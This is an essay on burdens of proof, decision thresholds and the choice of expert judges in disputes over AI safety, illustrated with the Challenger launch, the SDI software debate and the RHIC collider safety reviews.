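# Burden of proof and the choice of judge in disputes about the safety of advanced AI

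## What a burden of proof is and who can judge it

A burden of proof is the duty to convince whoever decides a disputed question. The party that bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Lawyers developed the idea for trials, but people also argue over burdens of proof wherever someone has to act before the facts are known, such as when a company wants to sell a new drug or an agency wants to launch a rocket.

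Some researchers warn that advanced AI systems could help people make weapons, or could act against human direction in ways nobody can correct. Others think these warnings are speculative and that heavy restrictions would sacrifice large benefits. Nobody can settle the matter by letting the worst case happen, so much of the argument is about procedure: whether developers must show that a model is safe before they release it or critics must show that it is dangerous before anyone can stop them, how strong the evidence must be, and who decides whether it is strong enough.

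### Four choices in a safety dispute

A burden of proof involves four choices that people tend to run together. The first is who bears the burden. The second is the standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be before the judge accepts a claim. The third is the default, meaning what happens while the question stays open, such as whether a drug stays on or off the market. The fourth is the judge, meaning whoever has the authority to declare the burden met. A law that put the burden on a company would sound strict but change nothing if it accepted a signed letter as proof and let the company decide whether the letter was sufficient.

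Wherever a society places the burden of proof, and whoever it chooses as judge, it will get some cases wrong. It may restrict a technology that would have been safe (a false alarm) or permit one that then does grave harm (a missed danger). Institutions older than AI regulation have also had to decide which mistake they would rather make, and they have reached different answers.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In many countries, a jury decides whether it has. If the prosecution fails, the accused goes free, and courts accept that some guilty people will be acquitted as a result. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. Prison is a harm that the state itself inflicts, usually on a much weaker party, so courts would rather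 acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

Drug regulators lean the other way. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually with controlled trials, that a new drug is safe and effective before it can sell the drug. Congress tightened these rules in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the country. Some patients die waiting for a drug that works, but nobody can identify them, while an official who approves a harmful drug can expect to face a hearing. The FDA does accept weaker early evidence for patients with deadly diseases and few other treatments, because a false alarm that keeps a working drug from them can also be fatal.

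Emergency room doctors treat chest pain as a possible heart attack until tests rule one out, so the burden of proof is on the reassuring explanation, and the default is to keep the patient. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas compared emergency rooms with criminal courts in a passage quoted by Huw Price, also a philosopher, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Doctors accept a very high rate of false positives to avoid sending a dying patient home, while courts accept false negatives to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that unequal costs of error justify unequal burdens of proof.

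### When restriction pays

Simple arithmetic makes that lesson exact. Suppose a decision maker can only restrict or permit a technology, which is either safe or dangerous. Let p be the chance that it is dangerous, B the benefits people lose if a safe technology is restricted, and L the loss if a dangerous one is permitted.

| | Safe (chance 1 − p) | Dangerous (chance p) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | cost B | no cost |
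| Permit | no cost | cost L |

On average, restricting costs (1 − p) × B and permitting costs p × L. Restriction pays when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × B. Add p × B to both sides and the condition becomes p × (B + L) > B, which gives the threshold:

p > B / (B + L)

When B = 1, the threshold is 1% if L = 99 and 10% if L = 9.

Two officials who have read the same studies may both put the chance of danger at 5% and still vote differently. One thinks the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the lost benefits and votes to restrict. The other thinks it would be nine times as bad and votes to permit. They agree about p and disagree about the stakes, though they will probably accuse each other of exaggerating or ignoring the risk. Further research on the technology will lead them to vote the same way only if it moves p below 1% or above 10%, or changes their minds about the stakes. Conversely,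 two people who accept L = 99 should both vote to restrict, even if one puts the danger at 2% and the other at 40%.

The same formula applies in court. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, which is one way to read Blackstone, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the "more likely than not" standard of ordinary civil cases.

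Requiring critics to show at least a 1% chance of danger is arithmetically the same as requiring developers to show at least a 99% chance of safety. Who bears the burden starts to matter when nobody can give a defensible estimate of the chance of danger, which is usually the case with a new technology. The side that had to produce the evidence then loses, and the default stands.

The formula allows only two options, though a real regulator could permit a trial run or attach conditions. It treats a ban, which officials can lift the next year, as being as final as extinction. It also assumes that restriction removes the whole danger. If a rival abroad would build the system anyway, restriction might prevent only a tenth of the expected loss. In that case, L falls from 99 to an effective 9.9, and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. A person who thinks restriction would not work therefore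 has good reason to demand stronger evidence of danger, even while agreeing about how terrible the danger would be.

A different problem arises when the loss, L, is very large. The threshold falls almost to zero, so anyone who can describe a sufficiently awful outcome can stop anything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imagined mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward for the victim's wallet. Price grants that the objection is reasonable and answers that a practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. That seems right, but the decision then depends less on the arithmetic and more on the choice of judge.

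The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this sort of reasoning into law. It is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proven it. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. Anyone who accepts the threshold formula should accept this version, since it only denies that p must be close to 1. A stronger version, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. How strict this is depends on the standard of proof. If proponents must rule out all risk, the rule in effect sets B at zero, the threshold drops to zero, and nearly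 everything fails, including many measures proposed as precautions.

### Two meanings of equal treatment

Complaints about double standards are common in safety disputes, and the word "symmetry" covers two different demands. One, symmetric skepticism, is about how to estimate p. It means testing claims of safety and claims of danger by the same standards of evidence. A company's test results and a critic's scenario face the same questions about who produced them, what they measured, and whether they could have come out otherwise.

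The other demand is for equal thresholds, so that nobody acts on a claim of danger until it is as probable as a claim of safety would have to be. That amounts to a threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if B equals L. Equal standards in estimating p do not imply equal thresholds for acting on it. For example, a cardiologist can read a heart trace without bias, put the chance of a heart attack at 3%, and still keep the patient overnight.

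Price, writing against a *Nature* editorial on AI risk, says that anyone who finds the lower bar for showing danger unfair has not understood risk management. He is right about thresholds, but the size of a feared disaster is no evidence that it will happen, and accepting weak arguments for danger because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance of disaster is 0.5% but reports 2% "to be on the safe side". With L = 99, the 1% threshold already contains all the caution that the stakes call for, and the padding leads to a ban where the adviser's real estimate would have led to permission. Treating p as zero because no one has proven the danger is the opposite error, and it is at least as common.

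### Whether scientists can leave the costs of error to others

Some philosophers have argued that it is impossible to divide the labour as all this suggests, with scientists supplying p and the public, through its representatives, supplying B and L. Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want a great deal of confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, and less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and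 whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

The natural reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide which hypotheses to accept. Rudner anticipated this and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p already accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p. His argument is a little hasty, because a scientist who reports "around 5%, perhaps as low as 1%" has not settled what anyone should do about it.

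Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), has a better answer, because she looks at what happens before anybody reports a number. She takes the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who used it for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and she finds it at every stage of research. Her example is dioxin, a pollutant that toxicologists tested on rats. In any one statistical test, a stricter cut-off yields fewer false positives but more false negatives. Only a better test reduces both, and even a two-year study with just 200 rats cost about $3 million. So somebody has to choose a balance between false positives, which can burden industry with needless rules, and false negatives, which can leave the public under-protected.

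In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists examined the livers of the study's female rats at least three times: for the original paper, in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. The seven experts who examined the slides in 1990 could not agree and resorted to majority voting. Their reading led the state of Maine to relax its regulation. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because an expert would recognise other signs of poisoning in the livers of the heavily dosed rats. Anyone who called the borderline growths harmless could foresee who would bear the consequences if that was wrong.

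MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, defends the separation of facts from values. He builds on Richard Jeffrey, who argued in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. When the choice of method matters, MacGillivray wants analysts to run several models, show how the results differ, and use them in a decision analysis with explicit values. He also relays the political objection that pathologists are unelected, so their preference between public health and industry costs should count no more than anyone else's. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These scientists must report their findings in a form policymakers can use, and she thinks that putting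 findings into that form requires value judgments.

MacGillivray's method is the better one for publishing results. For the rat livers, it would mean printing all three counts so that the regulator can see how the safe dose changes. But it oversimplifies how a number is produced, because a handful of people will have made many small judgements that no later analysis can vary. MacGillivray himself notes that fixed rules of method, which take some of these judgements away from individuals, only shift the responsibility to the institutions that write the rules. Douglas does not let values count as evidence and allows them to bear only on which error to risk. Even so, her view carries a danger of double counting. If scientists lean towards caution when they classify borderline cases, and officials then apply a low threshold to the result, they build in the same caution twice without the public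 knowing. Scientists can prevent this by stating which way they leaned.

### The *Challenger* launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing its seven crew members. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the solid-fuel boosters. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA to wait. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from nearly everyone involved, and the transcripts show that the burden of proof shifted from one side to the other that evening.

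NASA normally put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to fly. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and successive levels of officials reviewed the certificates. On 27 January, with about 26°F (−3°C) forecast for launch time, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA in a teleconference not to launch with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. Rubber stiffens in the cold, and they feared that it would seal too slowly. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, rejected their reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

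The engineers' evidence was thin. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for delay, admitted that he could not quantify his concern. Soot had blown past the seals on the 53°F flight, but also on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left far more soot, and blacker soot, and that he had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation to delay.

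Boisjoly testified that the engineers had had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe", the reverse of normal practice. Lund agreed and said he had noticed the switch only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. Nobody could have proved this. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals did not fail even on that flight, so an engineer who had "proved" that they would all fail would have been wrong.

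Another contractor's warning also failed to stop the launch that day. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. According to the Los Angeles Times report *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, a Rockwell manager testified that he had told NASA his company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, was waiting for an objection, and he took this as a concern, not a request to stop. If the burden of proof lies on those who want to launch, the launch should stop when a contractor cannot give that assurance.

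A false alarm that night meant waiting for warmer weather, while a missed danger meant losing seven lives and a spacecraft. If that loss was even 999 times as bad as the delay, the engineers didn't need to prove that the seals would fail. They needed only a reasonable case that the chance of failure was above one in a thousand. Their position does look somewhat stronger in hindsight, and Mulloy had a point when he asked in exasperation whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, since an agency that grounded its rockets for every unquantified worry would seldom fly. The four managers who judged the engineers' advice and reversed it worked for a company whose customer was waiting on the phone. The senior NASA officials who could have stopped the launch never heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, testified that he had decided not to report it to them.

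In this case people did disagree about p, by a factor of about 1,000. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that special care might bring this rate below 1 in 100 but not to 1 in 1,000.

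Managers relied on the record of safe flights, but it was too weak to support their case. *Challenger* had taken off on the programme's twenty-fifth mission, and if the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was still about 79%. Both camps would therefore have predicted a clean record. Feynman argued that the damage to the seals on earlier flights did distinguish between their views. Officials had noted that hot gas eroded the seals only a third of the way to the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and they called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so the erosion showed that the design had failed and gave no safety factor, just as a crack a third of the way through a beam would in a new bridge.

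### Knowledge and interest in the same people

Engineers also disagreed with one another in Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines, so we can't conclude that engineers tell the truth and managers do not. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer put it at 1 or 2 in 100. The engineers who knew the engines from building them gave an estimate more than thirty times lower than that of their customer's engineers.

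It is difficult to choose judges of a new technology because the people who understand it best are often credentialed insiders, who have recognised expertise but also work for, or belong to, the community under judgment. A panel without them may not follow the evidence, while a panel full of them invites capture, the drift of a judge towards the interests or outlook of those it judges. Years of shared work and assumptions are enough to cause capture, even if nobody is corrupt. Critics also have interests, in their reputations and funding, so symmetric skepticism applies to them too.

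Price advises decision makers to listen to experts, to expect unwelcome news from them, and to build institutions in which, for example, hospital managers cannot overrule consultants on critical care. This is good advice when everyone can see who the experts are. Price says the *Challenger* case was exceptionally clear-cut, because the engineers who gave the warning had designed the system.

For less clear cases, Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, classify expertise by what people can do rather than by their certificates. Someone with contributory expertise can add to a field. Someone with interactional expertise cannot, but knows enough to hold an interesting conversation with those who can, as a sociologist might after years among physicists. Referred expertise is experience of contributing to one field that helps a person manage or assess work in a related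 one. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, radioactive fallout landed on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, and government scientists disregarded the local sheep farmers, who knew how the sheep lived and how rain behaved on those hills. On Collins and Evans's account, the farmers had contributory expertise and the scientists should have learned from them. An eminent scientist from an unrelated field, however, has no more technical authority than any other citizen.

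Collins and Evans also distinguish expertise from political rights. People who will live with a decision deserve a say in it as citizens, even if they are not experts. Applied to the threshold formula, this means that people who know the technology should estimate p, while everyone who stands to gain or lose should have a say in B and L. It also suggests that even an honest panel of specialists should not decide how much risk the public bears.

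Whether a judge should sit as close to the work as possible depends partly on how distance affects certainty. Scientists directly involved in a controversy hear every counter-argument and stay unsure for longer than those one step away, who learn about it from summaries. Sociologists of science describe this effect as "distance lends enchantment". MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, describes a related pattern in technology. The people who produce the knowledge about a machine can be less certain than its committed users, who rely on it without seeing how the results came about. Outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise are also uncertain, so a graph of uncertainty against distance dips in the middle. Boisjoly and the managers at Marshall fit this pattern well, but Rocketdyne's engineers do not. Climate modelling also fits it imperfectly. Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed climate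 modellers and watched them at work, found that builders and users are often hard to tell apart, and that builders sometimes see the flaws in their models less well than some users do.

So people who work closely with a technology are not necessarily candid or doubtful about it, and a judge has to look for other signs. Collins and Evans list several that require little technical knowledge, including whether a claim is consistent with itself, whether the person making it has made unreliable claims before, and whether it is so self-serving as to cause concern. Feynman, who was not a rocket engineer, noticed an inconsistency of this kind at NASA. Officials refused to estimate reliability from the failure record of earlier rockets, on the ground that crewed flight was different, but they cited their own past successes as evidence. Noticing this required access to the documents and a seat on the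 commission, but not expertise in rocketry.

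## Whether missile-defence software could be trusted, 1983 to 1988

On 28 June 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for missile defence. His resignation letter came with eight short essays arguing that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting the software.

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars. Its planners imagined sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets, all in the roughly half an hour a missile takes to arrive. Engineers called this work "battle management", and no other part of the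 system could make up for its failure.

### Parnas's argument from untestability

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. Most physical structures behave continuously, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the response. An engineer who has tested a beam at 10 tonnes and at 20 can be fairly sure how it will behave at 15. In a program, changing one digit of the input can trigger a different set of instructions, so a correct result for one input doesn't guarantee a correct result for the next.

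Engineers can also do without continuity if a device has few enough states to test them all, or if it consists of many copies of one small circuit. Large programs meet neither condition. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that the US Congress had ordered, cited a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore. Checking every sum that an eight-digit calculator can do, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

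Parnas explained why much software works well enough anyway. Programmers expect to get it wrong at first, so they test it, release it once they are finding new errors slowly enough, and keep fixing it while it is in use. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

This method would not work for missile defence. Nobody could rehearse a realistic nuclear attack, and a real one would be over before anyone could repair a program. The Soviet Union would choose the decoys and could change them on the day of the attack. It would also destroy parts of the system during the battle, so the programmers could not know in advance which sensors and weapons would be left.

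Parnas then reviewed the proposed remedies. One was better programming methods, his own speciality, which he had been using since 1977 to rebuild a Navy program. That project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going in 1985. He concluded that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them, and that they worked best for people who had built similar software before, but nobody had built anything like the missile-defence software.

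He expected little from artificial intelligence. The popular approach at the time was to copy rules of thumb from human experts and add a rule whenever the program met a case it couldn't handle, which made the program's behaviour hard to predict. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there might be no human experts to copy.

Mathematical proof had two problems. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. Also, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle against unknown weapons. Better tools than those of 1985 could remove the first problem. The second would remain even if a computer could prove anything it was asked to, because the Soviet Union held the information needed to write the specification.

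### The Eastport reply

The panel continued without him and delivered its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), in December. Its members agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, and that neither AI nor proof would be enough by itself. They even judged most of the designs proposed so far infeasible, because the contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and left the software until last.

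They proposed giving the software less to do by replacing one centrally coordinated system with "battle groups" of neighbouring satellites that would mostly act on their own information. In their preliminary simulations of the first few minutes of an attack, while the missiles' engines are still burning, satellites that chose targets independently needed only about 20% more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. In return, engineers could test one group at a time and infer how the whole system would perform. Military planners already reasoned like this about America's own nuclear missiles, which nobody had ever fired all at once. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners could expect about 80% of the force to do the same, because one missile's malfunction doesn't usually cause another's.

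This is a good reply because it challenges the assumption that people would have to test the system as a whole, but it depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose each of 100 groups has a 90% chance of working. If they fail for unrelated reasons, about 90 will work, and the chance that fewer than 70 do is practically zero. But if they all run the same program, and the 10% risk is that an unforeseen decoy triggers the same error in every copy, there is a 10% chance that none will work. Tests of single groups would give the same 90% in both cases.

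The panel saw the danger and wanted different companies to write different software. It also wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes, and granted that the technique would look much worse if they do. Separate teams would also be working from the same guesses about Soviet weapons. The panel still wanted some coordination, with the system sharing out targets while the warheads coasted through space. It admitted that this part would be hard to test directly and would have to rely on simulation.

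Parnas had already given a reason to doubt the inference from parts to whole. In his experience, programs meant to keep working when components fail had succeeded only when the designers could predict the likely failures from past ones, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and its deadlines could slip. He thought battle management met none of these conditions. In a 1987 letter that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, he added that software becomes trustworthy "after real use, not before". If he was right, Eastport's plan only reduced the problem, since each battle group would also be facing a real attack for the first time.

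### The finding of 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office that worked for Congress, took a position closer to Parnas's. It concluded that there was a "significant probability", meaning one "large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real war. It defined catastrophic failure as a fall to 10% or less of expected performance, so a defence built to stop 10,000 warheads would stop at most 1,000.

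OTA reached this judgement by comparing SDI with other systems, because nobody knew how to calculate the figure. Its staff listed traits that dependable large systems tend to share, including long use, a predictable environment, failures with minor consequences, stable requirements and well-understood predecessors. The telephone network had all five. Safeguard, an earlier and more limited American missile defence, had the last two, and SDI had none.

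Supporters themselves had cited the telephone network as an example. Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at AT&T Bell Laboratories, thought it had already demonstrated most of what battle management would need. But some of the people who designed and maintained Bell's switching systems told Congress in a letter that new equipment rarely worked reliably at first. Even after rigorous testing, they wrote, the software went into service with about one error per thousand lines. The telephone company could reroute calls while it fixed the errors.

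SDI officials answered that testing would be adequate, and that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship-defence system without complete system tests. OTA replied that Aegis had faced only tests and simulations, so its success was still partly unproven. OTA also doubted Eastport's savings, because exchanging a little tracking data reliably takes nearly as much complicated software as exchanging a lot, and because nobody had released the analysis behind the 20% figure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected OTA's conclusions and again defended decentralised control as the way to simplify the software.

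OTA's wording was compatible with a wide range of probabilities, since a person could take either a 5% or a 60% chance of failure seriously. The Los Angeles Times, in *Catastrophic Failure*, restated it as "a very good chance", a stronger claim than OTA had made.

### Proof of impossibility or grounds for trust

Frederick Brooks, a well-known software engineer, told a Senate subcommittee that he saw "no reason why we could not build" the software with existing technology. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) by computer scientists who disagreed with the critics argued against the claim that sufficiently reliable programs were impossible. This framing required the critics to prove that such programs could never be written, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seals would fail.

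Parnas invited this reading to some extent. He wrote that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built", and that he could not build one himself even with unlimited resources. But his argument supports a different claim he made, that the country would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". A program could work perfectly when needed even if nobody had grounds to expect it to. If the burden of proof is on those who want the country to rely on the system, Parnas only has to show that they cannot give grounds for expecting it to work, not that it would fail.

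Supporters reasonably replied that they were not yet asking anyone to rely on the software. They wanted research to continue until the early 1990s, when a future president and Congress would decide whether to go further. "Nobody has shown that it is impossible" is a reasonable standard for funding research, where a mistake mainly wastes money, but a poor one for deployment, and the SDI organisation did not plan to raise it much. According to OTA, the organisation proposed to commit to a first phase with a "partial understanding" of the next one.

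The right standard also depends on what the defence was for. If the United States gave up its own missiles and relied on the defence, it could lose its cities if the system failed, and even a 1% chance of failure might be too high. For the first deployments, the Eastport panel aimed only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. Untestability partly helps with that aim, because the Soviet Union could not test the system either. Its planners would have to assume that the defence might work, and that might deter them even if it wouldn't. Parnas was answering the president's promise, and he seems to have been right about that. His argument is much weaker against a defence that nobody intends to trust, although such a defence might not be worth its price.

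### The panels and their interests

The SDI organisation paid members of its computing panel $1,000 a day, according to Parnas (1988) in *SDI*. The panel met for 17 days that summer, so a member paid for every day would have earned $17,000. Parnas was more concerned that all the members, as he wrote in his essays, "stand to profit from continuation of the program". He added that none of them had built real battle-management software. The panel's report names eight members besides its support staff: four from universities, two from the Office of Naval Research, one from a defence contractor, and a retired Air Force general at a private firm. They recommended more research on software, hardware and networks, which would have brought money to their own fields.

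Their colleagues had similar incentives. In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas recalled scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI wasn't real but told him that "it is good for my laboratory". Some old friends had written to him that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. This is one man's account of private exchanges, but it describes a plausible kind of capture, in which nobody has a reason to stop the programme even though nobody lies about the software.

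The Eastport members did, however, tell their client that its contractors' designs would probably not work, which a panel eager to please would probably not have done. Parnas had interests as well. He gave up the fee and expected to lose all his military contracts, though he did not lose them straight away. By 1987 he no longer wanted any, because he had stopped seeing the US military as a force for security. A suspicious reader could wonder whether his politics came before his technical conclusions, which he had said in 1985 were not political. But other computer scientists could check his essays step by step without trusting him, which they could not do with the 20% figure.

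OTA handled the problem by putting people with opposing interests on one advisory panel. Parnas sat on it with Charles Seitz, who had pulled the Eastport report together, and with executives from companies such as Hughes and McDonnell Douglas. The panel advised, but OTA's staff wrote the findings, which no panel member had to endorse. The Defense Department still had some control over what the public could read. OTA delivered a classified version in August 1987, and the public version of May 1988 omitted the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat or destroy the system. OTA objected that the department was stifling public debate without keeping anything from an adversary.

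### What would have counted against Parnas

Some of Parnas's claims would have been easy to refute if they were false. He wrote that nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing under realistic conditions. One clear counterexample would have disproved this, and Minuteman and Aegis were proposed as counterexamples.

OTA credits Parnas with suggesting that software is trustworthy when people can be confident that the chance of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low, and it gives 1 in 1,000 as an example. This standard does not require perfection, although Halpern (2005), in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, later described the critics' case that way. Random testing can provide the sort of confidence he described. If a program fails catastrophically in one in every 1,000 situations, the chance that it gets through 3,000 random tests without such a failure is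 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A clean run of that length would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is lower.

The calculation works only if the tests are a fair sample of what the program will face in use. Callers on a telephone network behave much the same from one week to the next, but Soviet commanders would have deliberately chosen an attack that the defence was unlikely to have been tested against. So other software could meet Parnas's standard, but SDI could not have met it through any number of peacetime tests. Supporters could reasonably object that the standard rules out any large missile defence in advance, however good. Parnas would have had to accept that, along with the risk that the country might turn down a shield that would have worked.

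He also never estimated how likely the system was to fail. Showing that nobody can know whether a program will work doesn't show that it probably won't, and OTA had to use its own judgement to reach the second conclusion. His prediction that 20 more years of research would make no difference was never tested, because the United States never built the system he was criticising.

In 2004 the United States began to deploy a much smaller system, with interceptors in Alaska and California. Cimbala (2014), in *Review Essay (No. 21)*, notes that its test results were mixed even in conditions that seemed to favour the defence. These results fit Parnas's argument but are weak evidence for it, since an interceptor can miss for many reasons besides software.

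Cimbala was reviewing Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013), a history of how physicists and computer scientists have advised on missile defence since 1949. Slayton found that members of each profession disagreed among themselves, so leaving the question to "the experts" would not have settled it. The choice of profession also mattered, because physicists and computer scientists tended to notice different difficulties. Slayton argues that, as a physical system, missile defence has better prospects today than in the Cold War because there are fewer missiles to stop. But as an information system it faces what she calls "arbitrary complexity": threats come from more places, and both the threats and what governments want from the software keep changing.

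## Whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth, 1999 to 2012

In July 1999 Scientific American printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who wondered whether a new particle collider on Long Island might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea in his reply, but added that the collisions might produce "strangelets", specks of a hypothetical form of matter. Newspapers soon warned that strangelets could convert the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears* (1999) reported that the collider's owner, Brookhaven National Laboratory, had said in a press release that there was "no chance" of a disaster. Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists to review the danger, but they did not report until late September, after the press release. One was Wilczek, and another, Wit Busza,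 led one of the experiments planned for the collider.

Nobody could test missile-defence software under the conditions that mattered. Switching on a collider would test whether it was safe, but if the critics were right, it would also cause the disaster they feared. So the reviewers had to argue from theory and from collisions that happen in nature.

### Cosmic rays as a safety test

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) drives gold nuclei into each other at nearly the speed of light. One fear was that these collisions could make a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei repel one another because they are all positively charged, but a negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow, and it might not stop until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a panel of Jaffe,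 Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for this. Strange matter must be stable, strangelets must last long enough, they must be negatively charged, and a collision must be able to make them. The panel thought all four unlikely, especially the last, because a violent collision is unlikely to assemble a large object.

The panel also had evidence that depended less on theory. The Moon has survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei. By the panel's count, iron nuclei have collided on its surface about 10^28 times, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years.

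Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, three physicists connected with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found a gap in this argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* A cosmic ray that hits the Moon strikes a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet they form keeps moving fast and would probably break up in the rock. In a collider the nuclei meet head-on, so a strangelet could come to rest intact. The three therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in newly forming stars and blow them up. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, so the physicists put the chance of disaster below 1 in 500 million for each year that RHIC ran.

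This argument also had a gap, because a strangelet that lasted only a fraction of a second would decay long before it reached a star but could still do damage on Long Island. The Brookhaven panel conceded in a revised version of its review that the bound "evaporates" for such short-lived strangelets. It thanked Wagner and the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent for letters about them.

The panel answered that cosmic rays were not central to its case. It said an assumption that defeats the cosmic-ray argument doesn't make strangelets any likelier, and that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". This is fair, because anyone can invent a particle with exactly the properties it needs to escape detection. But the first version of the review had ended by calling the cosmic-ray evidence "ample reassurance", and the revised case relied on theories about a kind of matter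 whose properties nobody could calculate reliably.

### How small a risk is small enough

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) took the physicists' figures as given and asked whether they were small enough. A bound of 1 in 500 million per year on the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 50 million over RHIC's planned ten years. With six billion people at risk, that allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The first Brookhaven review had included a bound of 1 in 10,000, or up to 600,000 expected deaths, and described it as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

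After Kent objected, the panel removed such phrases and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent was satisfied with the revision as science but not as policy. He understood that the US government had approved the experiments partly because of the first version, and as far as he knew, Brookhaven had not sought approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version.

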